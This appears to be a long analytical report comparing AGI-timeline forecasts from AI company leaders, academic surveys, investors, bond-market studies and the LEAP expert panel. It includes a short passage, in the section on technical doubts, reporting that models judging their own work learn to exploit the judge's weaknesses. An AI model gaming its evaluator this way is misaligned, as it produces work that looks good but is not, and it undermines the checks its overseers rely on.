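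The question was about a method and gave no date, so the finding doesn't show that most researchers think AGI is far away or that progress has stalled, as news coverage often claims. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more good idea, and that someone will have it by 2027, should answer "unlikely", and so should one who thinks AGI is impossible. Sutskever would presumably have sided with the 76%, despite expecting human-level learning within 20 years.

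It also isn't clear what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the report came out, and companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning on long tasks. Respondents would disagree about whether that is scaling up or something new, so both sides could say they had been right if OpenAI built an automated researcher in 2028.

The finding counts against one of the companies' arguments. Amodei's forecast for mid-2028 depends on the scaling laws, but most respondents to the AAAI's survey thought scaling wouldn't be enough even with no deadline, though they didn't have to say what was missing.

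### The technical case for doubt

Academic sceptics often say that current models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. A model learns mostly during training, and the numbers that encode what it knows normally stay fixed once people are using it. It can read a project's files and keep notes, but it doesn't get better at a job over the months as an employee does. If experienced people are valuable because of that sort of learning, a model could do everything a new hire can do and still never replace the colleague who trained them. METR's time horizons can't rule this out, because the people METR times are also new to the project.

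Results from 2026 count against a strong version of this objection, that models without continual learning can do only short tasks. GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week. But nobody has shown that notes and long inputs will also be enough for work that takes a person a year. Models still do poorly on the work of Epoch's staff and on OpenAI's code for serving models. In both cases, it helps to have knowledge that colleagues pick up gradually and rarely write down. These failures fit the sceptics' view, although weaker judgment or poor checking could also cause them.

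A second missing ability is causal reasoning. Suppose hospital records show more deaths among patients who took a certain drug. The drug might be harmful, or doctors might give it mainly to the sickest patients, and both explanations can fit the records exactly. To tell them apart, someone has to run an experiment or know how doctors prescribe the drug. Sceptics argue that a language model, which learns by predicting text, can repeat people's conclusions about causes but can't reliably reach new ones.

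This argument was stronger when models only produced text. An agent that changes a program, runs it and measures the effect is doing an experiment, and reinforcement learning rewards it for finding changes that work. Claude Mythos Preview's large speedups of training code, for example, would have been very hard to achieve without finding out what was slowing the code down. But in Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistook the effect of its own settings for a failing of the models it was testing, an error a careful student would have avoided by checking the settings first. Models seem to find causes well when they can easily try many things and get a clear score, and less well when they need to check their own set-up for errors.

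Sceptics also argue that benchmarks overstate real skill. The evidence for this is now very good, and much of it comes from the companies, including the internal figures that Naam compared with benchmark-based time horizons.

The gap that Naam found is large but implies a fairly short delay. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are each just over five doublings. If horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, they are about a year and a half behind horizons on benchmarks. The gap would delay AGI by decades only if horizons on real work grew much more slowly than those on benchmarks.

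OpenAI's internal results offer a rough test. In October 2026, its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a drop of about 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If the success rate fell by the same amount with the next doubling, agents would have succeeded at about 24% of eight-to-sixteen-hour tasks. In March, they succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so the length of task they could complete at roughly that rate would have doubled twice in seven months, almost exactly METR's pace. This is weak evidence because it relies on one extrapolated figure and on tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate, but it gives no sign that real work is falling further behind.

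A more serious problem is that much valuable work can't be graded reliably. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of research on models that improve themselves, concludes that self-training works in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but works less well where answers can't be checked. When a model judges its own attempts, training teaches it to exploit the judge's weaknesses. More computing power doesn't obviously help, because it also gives the model more chances to find those weaknesses. The review also finds that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

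The results of 2026 fit this objection better than the others. AI settled a Millennium Prize problem, with a computer-checkable proof, far sooner than AI Impacts' respondents had expected. Models also designed AI evaluations for METR, work that only expert judgment can grade, and those evaluations were useless by comparison.

Even so, the objection is a stronger reason to expect uneven progress than a halt. Claude's research judgment improved by Anthropic's measure, even though such judgment is hard to grade. AI research is also easier to grade than most research, because many experiments produce a number, such as a model's error rate. Current methods could therefore automate a good deal of AI research while remaining poor at history or management. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and companies is about whether the automated part would then produce better methods for the rest.

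### How fast researchers want AI to develop

Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Earlier surveys found less support for slowing down. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In a University College London (UCL) survey, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it (Tech Brew, April 2025). In the AAAI's survey, 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people could fully control the resulting systems.

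Opinion has probably moved towards caution, but the questions differ too much to tell how far. "Slowing or stopping" covers both a short delay and a permanent ban. Someone who opposes going as fast as possible may be content with the present speed, and someone who opposes a halt may still want a slowdown.

The November result doesn't necessarily mean that researchers now expect powerful AI soon. In the UCL survey, respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development, and some researchers may want to slow down because of harms that AI already causes. The UCL team asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and concluded that most were not thinking of an existential threat (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan et al.,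 2026) draws on the same survey to argue that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

The UCL survey's weakness is its response rate. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, puts it at 4% and says the UCL team left out about a fifth of completed responses. A response rate that low would be a concern regardless of who reported it.

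### How much of the gap comes from old surveys

People often contrast company leaders who expect AGI by about 2030 with researchers who expect it in 2047. Hassabis's forecast is the easiest to compare with the survey, because he gave a date, 2030, by which he sees a 50% chance of AGI. He and the researchers appear to be 17 years apart.

Part of this gap comes from how the questions were worded. Hassabis gave a year for a stated probability, as did half of AI Impacts' respondents. That half put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, so the gap falls to ten years when we compare answers to the same kind of question.

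The researchers were also forecasting something harder than Hassabis was. As Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, HLMI covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. Hassabis's definition covers only cognitive abilities, so it doesn't require a robot that can wire a house for less than an electrician charges. Including physical tasks must make the researchers' date later, but nobody asked them about cognitive work alone, so the size of the effect is unknown.

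The survey also dates from October 2023, before reasoning models existed. Researchers' forecast date moved by 13 years in the 16 months between the previous survey and this one. Another change of that size would more than close the remaining ten-year gap, though that doesn't mean one has happened.

AI Impacts' latest survey only partly solves the problem. Over 1,000 authors answered it in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't release it until 21 months later, in September 2026. At the pace Epoch estimates, the best ECI score has risen by about 27 points since the survey was answered, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A journalist who cites the survey as what researchers think in late 2026 is therefore reporting views they formed when models were much weaker.

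The 2023 answers already overlapped with the companies' forecasts. Among respondents who gave years, at least 15% expected a 50% chance of HLMI by 2030. They were as optimistic about the date as Hassabis is now, even though HLMI is harder to achieve than what he forecasts. At least another 15% put that point 50 or more years away. The gap between the average researcher and Hassabis is smaller than the gap between the two ends of the survey.

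Researchers have also long taken seriously the idea that AI could speed up its own development. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents were more cautious about speed when asked how likely technological progress was to be dramatically faster after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer was 20% for two years after HLMI and 80% for thirty years after.

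Academics now discuss recursive self-improvement as something that might happen soon. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that the abilities of current models make it "seem plausible". ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on the subject for 2026. University researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. These academics may be unusual in their field, and the paper's coauthors may not agree on how likely an intelligence explosion is.

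The age of the surveys probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In spring 2026, the median expert in LEAP, a repeated survey of experts and other forecasters, still expected 2030 to be the year when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

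## What investors expect

Investors rarely give a date for AGI, so anyone who wants their forecast of AI has to infer it from asset prices, surveys of where they put their money, or what they build. Most of this evidence reflects what investors expect to earn, which can differ greatly from what they expect AI to be able to do.

### What each kind of investor is betting on

Venture investors expect most of the young companies they back to fail. Suppose a fund thinks that an AI start-up has a 5% chance of becoming 40 times as valuable and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average the stake returns twice its cost, so the fund should buy it despite being 95% sure of losing the money. A high valuation in a private funding round therefore doesn't show that the buyers think success is likely. It also may not reflect what most investors think, because the most optimistic funds set the price and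 sceptics have no easy way to bet against a company without public shares.

Some of this money comes from people who expect a transformation soon. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin, an economist, said that people in San Francisco were committing tens of billions of dollars and their careers to the belief that something like another Industrial Revolution was close.

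Clients often compare the results of managers who invest in listed companies with an index over a few months or years. A manager who avoids AI shares during a boom may lose clients long before a crash proves the decision right. This may explain why managers' allocation to shares in August 2026 was the highest since November 2021, even though they named an AI bubble as the biggest danger to markets more often than any other risk. Xu's *BofA Global Fund Manager Survey*, a Chinese-language news report, describes both findings.

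Some large banks were still optimistic in November. Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to rise 17% over 12 months, and Morgan Stanley thought AI spending could make 2027 a good year for taking risks, according to Al Bayan's *Biggest Cut in Funds' Bets on Technology Shares in 20 Years* (2026), an Arabic version of a Bloomberg report. Both forecasts could come true without AGI.

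Lenders need the borrower to survive long enough to repay them. If a company's bond pays one percentage point a year more than a safe government bond, and lenders would recover 60% of their money in a default, the extra interest covers their expected losses as long as the chance of default is below 2.5% a year. A lender can therefore be confident that a data centre's owner will repay without having an opinion on AGI. A lender who expects AGI soon might still refuse the loan because a competitor could capture the owner's customers.

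Hyperscalers invest in their own data centres, and their leaders can keep building even when they expect the industry to build too much. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, a forum post by the economist Caleb Maresca, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in a podcast interview that "there will be overbuild" and that everybody was going to race. Zuckerberg's willingness to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars follows similar reasoning. These companies may also spend heavily on AI to keep the customers of their existing businesses, even if they expect only an average return.

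### Why a share price is not a forecast of capability

In principle, a share is worth the profits its owners will receive, discounted for delay and risk. More capable AI raises that value only if the company can charge for it.

A hypothetical AI service does a job worth $100 to a customer and costs $10 to run. A company with no competitors could charge nearly $100 and keep almost $90. If three companies offer equally good services, each can win customers by undercutting the others until the price is close to $10, and customers get almost all of the benefit. If better models then make the job worth $200, competition still keeps the price close to $10, so the companies earn no more than before.

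Profit therefore depends on a company's lead over its competitors, which can be as short as Claude Fable 5.2's on the ECI in November. Fast progress can reduce profit by shortening that lead. A developer that spends $1 billion on training a model and stays ahead for 18 months has to earn about $56 million a month, after running costs, to recover the money while it is ahead. If competitors catch up in six months, that rises to about $167 million.

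The profit may also go to a different industry, such as chipmaking or electricity, and profits can rise without any new capability if competitors drop out or customers find it hard to switch. Investors who own the wrong companies can lose money because AI is *more* capable than they expected. In February 2026, Citrini published an essay describing a scenario in which AI replaces large numbers of white-collar workers by 2028 and consumer spending then collapses. The essay spread very widely, and some people blamed it for a fall in share prices around the same time. Halperin wasn't convinced by its economics, because somebody has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces.

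A crash in AI shares would be weak evidence that capability forecasts were wrong. The dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many investors, but internet use kept growing.

### The November 2026 fund manager survey

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month about where they invest their clients' money. Its survey of 6 to 12 November covered 169 investors who manage $461 billion. A net 12% were overweight in technology shares, down from 37% in October, the largest monthly fall since June 2006 (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, Reuters).

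"Overweight" means holding more of something than a benchmark index does. The net figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. For example, it would fall from 37% to 12% if the share of managers who were overweight fell from 50% to 40% and the share who were underweight rose from 13% to 28%. The figure counts managers, so the fall doesn't mean they sold two thirds of their technology shares. Even after the fall, more managers were overweight than underweight.

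A record 38% said companies were investing too much. Bloomberg also describes this as a net figure. If it is, the share who said so was probably higher. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). The table compares some of November's answers with August's. The November figure for an AI bubble comes from EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026).

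| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging event) | AI bubble, 32% | AI bubble, 34% |
| Capex cut by a hyperscaler | 71% expected none in 2026 | 52% expected one within six months |
| Likeliest source of a credit crisis | Hyperscalers' capex, 38% | Hyperscalers' bonds, 38% |
| Next likeliest source | Private credit, 23% | Private credit, 30% |

Fear of a bubble hardly changed, since two percentage points is only three or four people in a survey of this size. Expectations about spending changed much more, though the two questions covered different periods. August's question covered the next four and a half months, while November's covered a period that runs into May 2027 and includes the winter results season, when many companies announce their budgets for the year. The longer period may explain some of the increase in respondents expecting a cut,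 but probably not the whole switch from a large majority expecting no cut to a small majority expecting one.

The Reuters and Bloomberg reports don't attribute the fall to doubts about what AI can do. John says that investors expected slower capital spending, and that worries about spending on data centres after the US midterm elections had caused technology shares to fall sharply. Bloomberg also cites doubts about whether the spending would pay off, and concern that share prices had risen faster than profits. An index of chipmakers' shares had fallen 27% since early October. Investors also worried about debt, and EconoTimes reports that 31% named a credit crisis at a hyperscaler as a tail risk.

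The models had not disappointed either, since Epoch announced the new capability record while the survey was under way. Some managers may still have doubted that AI would be useful enough to justify the spending. That is partly a doubt about capability, but the reported answers don't separate it from doubts about price, competition or timing.

The technology figure also mostly covers chipmakers, hyperscalers and software companies. Anthropic wasn't due to price its first public shares until the week the results came out, so managers had few ways to invest directly in a frontier company that didn't also run a large older business. A spending cut would hurt chipmakers first, but it might help the hyperscalers' shareholders, who would keep the cash.

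August's survey came closer to a forecast of AI's effects by asking the managers about jobs. It found that 58% expected no broad disruption to the labour market before 2028, and 31% expected AI never to disrupt it materially. The first answer doesn't contradict Amodei, who expects powerful AI by about mid-2028. The second seems to conflict with most of the company leaders' forecasts, unless those managers think even superhuman AI would not affect most people's jobs.

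### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Interest rates can reflect investors' expectations about AI regardless of which companies profit. If people expected AI to make the whole economy grow very fast, most would have less reason to save, because they would expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar would matter less to them. Borrowers would then have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend. People who expected AI to kill everyone would also have little reason to save. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this argument as the basis for a method of forecasting AI.

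The simplest version uses the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. Extinction risk adds a term δ, the chance of extinction each year, so that r = ρ + δ + γg.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, and nobody expects extinction. The real rate is then 3% if growth is 2%, and 11% if growth is 10%. If investors see a 20% chance of the faster growth, the probability-weighted average is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 11% = 4.6%, which is 1.6 percentage points higher than without AI. Chow and colleagues consider growth of 30% a year, which gives a real rate of 31% with the same ρ and γ. The result depends heavily on γ, which economists usually estimate at between 0.5 and 5. Across that range, eight extra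 points of growth could add between 4 and 40 points to the rate.

The simple average works well if each year has a separate 20% chance of fast growth. But AI might bring either decades of fast growth or none. In that case, the value of a 30-year bond is the average of its *prices* in the two scenarios. Its yield, the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it to maturity, then rises only from 3% to about 3.7%. Even a 20% chance of extinction next year would add no more than about 0.7 points, because the bond keeps its full value in the other 80% of cases. Long-term yields should therefore rise noticeably if investors are nearly certain of a transformation, but the effect of a 20% chance could easily go unnoticed.

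Share prices are harder to use for this purpose, even for the market as a whole. If risk is ignored and profits grow at the same rate as the economy, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by r − g. When γ is 1, faster growth raises r and g equally and leaves the price unchanged. When γ is 2 and ρ is 1%, raising growth from 2% to 10% cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to 9 times, because the higher discount rate outweighs the larger future profits. Extinction risk also lowers share prices, so a rise in the market could reflect either more optimism about growth or less fear of extinction.

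Chow and colleagues base their evidence that growth and real interest rates move together on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from countries including the US and the UK. Higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Earlier studies often found a weak or negative relationship, which Chow and colleagues attribute to the use of past inflation to estimate expected inflation. They also find a positive relationship in forecasters' expectations for up to 89 countries. The long-run data are limited, because the US bond series begins in 1999 and its 20-year periods nearly all overlap. None of the countries has grown at close to 30% a year, so the method assumes that the pattern also holds at growth rates far above those in the data.

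When Chow and colleagues first published the argument as a blog post in January 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. If markets are wrong, an investor could profit by betting against long-term bonds, but only if other investors change their minds while the money is still useful, which for someone who expects extinction means before it happens.

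Real rates have since risen. In the March 2026 interview, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explained most of the increase since the pandemic, and that borrowing by technology companies had probably added to it. He still saw no sign that investors were confident of 30% growth in the next 20 or 30 years, though he said 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. A rate of 2.75% is close to the 3% that the Ramsey rule gives for ordinary growth in the example above, but nobody knows ρ and γ well enough to rule out a one-in-five chance of much faster growth.

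### How bonds react to new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in interest rates, so its method doesn't depend on knowing their normal level. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. If investors learn something about AI's future from these releases, and think AI will change the whole economy, yields on US government bonds should move around those dates.

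Bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates within the same years 5,000 times and measured how often yields moved as much. They also divided the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases ("faster") and later around 13 ("slower"). The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

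| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| 17 "faster" | 0.7% | 4% |
| 13 "slower" | 98% | 74% |

Yields therefore fell mainly when a release was good news about AI progress. This is fairly strong evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, because government bonds have no direct connection to the AI industry. The S&P 500 and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia showed no clear pattern around releases.

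The evidence has weaknesses. Sixteen of the dates fell in 2025, so their six-week windows overlap heavily. In a second test, which shifted the whole series of yields forwards or backwards in time, the result for "faster" releases was statistically significant over 15 days (p = 0.03) but not over 30 (p = 0.12). Leaving out any three dates didn't change the direction of the "faster" result, though some of these omissions made it statistically insignificant. Andrews and Farboodi had already found falling yields in an earlier version that covered only 2023 and 2024, so the pattern doesn't depend on the latest data.

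### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Under the Ramsey rule, good news about growth should raise yields, so a fall would mean that investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of some extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, if γ is 2. Over 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 points, most of a normal 2% growth rate, which is hard to believe. A lower chance of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation either, because it should have affected ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity equally, but the prices of long-term ordinary bonds rose more.

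One alternative is greater uncertainty, which makes people save more in case things go badly. In a standard extension of the Ramsey rule, uncertainty about growth lowers the real rate by γ²/2 times the variance of growth. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rate falls by two points, enough to cancel the effect of a one-point increase in expected growth. But Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of this in their data.

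A more promising explanation is that the people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Households that depend on wages, for example, might expect AI to make them poorer and save more as a precaution. In an earlier model of Maresca's, the safe rate rose instead, because people saved heavily to compete for a larger share of future wealth and would lend only at higher rates. Both models are internally consistent, so theory alone can't determine whether AI would raise or lower interest rates.

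Other economists suggest that AI's gains go to wealthy people who save most of them, which increases demand for safe bonds. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that yields can fall without investors becoming less hopeful about growth, because faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. But the cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear pattern around AI releases, which is some evidence against their explanation.

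Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar could be as valuable to people as it is now, even after they become richer. They would then have no reason to save less, and real rates might not rise even if growth were very fast. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, but point out that extinction risk would still push rates up.

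Professional investors and policymakers haven't settled the question either. PIMCO, a large bond manager, argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower interest rates in the medium term even if it raises growth later. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated AI's effect.

These objections weaken the argument that low rates prove investors doubt AI. If good news about AI lowers yields, investors could expect a great deal from AI even with a real rate of 2.75%. But the objections don't show that investors do expect this, and a reaction to new models is weak evidence of when they expect AGI.

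Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* offers a clue about which explanation is right. Andrews and Farboodi report its finding that yields fell around releases of closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would make sense if bond investors care about who gets the money from AI as well as how capable it becomes. However, the number of releases is small, and open-weight models usually differ from closed ones in other ways.

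## How far the groups differ on the same questions

Company leaders, academic researchers and investors have mostly answered different questions, so some of their apparent disagreement may come from differences in the questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by putting the same questions to several groups at once. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 as a three-year project with roughly monthly surveys.

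### Who is on the panel

The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would likely consult. The table shows who took part in the first three surveys, or waves, as reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

| Group | Number | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
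| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| AI policy experts | 119 | Most work at think tanks and research institutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Strong records in forecasting tournaments |
| US public | About 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in earlier studies |

LEAP has no category for investors, so it can test only whether people in the AI industry agree with academics. Panelists have forecast company valuations and data-centre construction, for example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, but their answers don't show what investors expect.

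Only 57 of the 1,640 industry staff on the institute's lists took part, or 3.5%, compared with 8% to 11% in the other professions. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can't help if the lab employees who declined have different views from those who accepted.

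Each survey has five or six questions. For questions about quantities, panelists usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and the institute awards accuracy prizes, using scoring rules that reward people for stating what they really believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

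### Differences between professions

The four professions gave similar forecasts in 2025. Murphy and colleagues compared all six pairs of professions on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20.

With about 70 people in each group, this test would miss a gap of a third of a standard deviation about half the time. Many of the 68 forecasts also cover different years or percentiles of the same question, so they aren't all independent. The result is evidence against a wide gap between professors and industry staff, but a small, consistent gap could still exist.

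If industry staff and professors do largely agree, company leaders are the outliers. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert, by contrast, expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, which is slower than the recent trend of 6.8%. Only about a quarter of the industry panelists work at one of the five leading companies, so LEAP can't show whether Amodei's own staff share his view.

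Experts differed more from the public than from each other. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from roughly 4% in late 2024, while the public's median was 10%. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%. Still, the groups' forecasts overlapped substantially. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties, and faster progress than a superforecaster about 55% of the time.

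Superforecasters usually agreed with experts, and when they disagreed, they mostly expected less. The largest exception was in medicine, where superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

### The argument over "rapid progress"

One question in the first wave asked about AI progress in general. It described three levels that AI might have reached by the end of 2030, in outline as follows:

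- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and unloads the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, writes books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, and cuts years of research to months or days.

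AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

Critics objected to both the scenarios and the reported result. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) argued that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. Someone who expected AI to stagnate still had to choose it, and presenting it as the minimum may have led others to expect more. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the *best* match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

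The software part of that scenario looks less ambitious now than it did in 2025. OpenAI estimates that its agents already complete about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. This estimate is not evidence about household robots. Nobody can tell how much the scenarios influenced the answers without trying a version that includes stagnation.

The other objection is to reading the 23% as a probability. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. The two numbers can be very different, as the pseudonymous writer titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025).

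Suppose a respondent sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to report rapid progress if it happens, and 15% to report it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%. Because the institute scored answers by squared error, her best answer is 30%, not the 20% that most readers would want to know. If it had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 15%.

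The institute asked respondents to predict the panel's votes because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but votes can be counted and the best predictions rewarded. It accepted the criticism of its wording and now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question but may not reflect what respondents meant. titotal suspects that many gave their own probability of the rapid scenario instead, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so.

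The 23% figure is therefore poor evidence of how likely experts think rapid progress is. The finding that experts expect slower progress than company leaders doesn't depend on that figure, because LEAP later asked about AGI more directly.

### What "2050" means

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allowed the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

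The median expert gave an 80% chance, and a median date of 2050 if it happened. The institute's own heading gives 2050 without the condition, which makes AGI sound closer than the panel thinks it is. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
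| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the expert who gave the median probability may not have given the median date. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

Demis Hassabis sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, while the median LEAP expert sees only about a 20% chance by 2039. Both definitions of AGI exclude physical work, but some of the gap may come from other differences between them, because LEAP's AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in *every* desk job and a majority of the panel has to agree that it does.

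LEAP's even-odds date is also about ten years later than the 2047 date AI Impacts found for HLMI in 2023, even though HLMI includes physical tasks and AI has improved greatly since that survey. The makeup of the panels could explain the gap, since more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists, while AI Impacts surveyed only people who publish AI research. LEAP's strict definition may also contribute. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that experts' dates must have moved much earlier since 2023.

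LEAP hadn't asked this AGI question before, so its results can't show whether the same people changed their dates. It did repeat a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century") and agriculture at level 9 ("millennium"). Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

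Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap roughly halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. On average, experts now see a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040.

Most individuals changed their minds only slightly. About three quarters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. They all answered before GPT-6 Astra was released and before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, so their views may have changed again since.

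### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide spread of forecasts can come from experts who disagree with each other or from experts who are each unsure. Statisticians can separate the two with the law of total variance:

total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of people's central forecasts

Suppose one person's forecast for AGI is centred on 2030, with a standard deviation of 4 years, and another's is centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of 10 years. Their variances are 16 and 100, which average 58. Each central date is 10 years from the overall average of 2040, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 158, of which 37% comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty and 63% from their disagreement.

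Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in forecasts from LEAP's first three waves to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If the experts all adopted the same central forecast but remained as unsure as before, about half of the variance would remain. The researchers estimated these shares by fitting curves to three percentiles per person, so the results depend on assumptions about extreme outcomes. If experts' ranges are too narrow, the true share from uncertainty should be larger.

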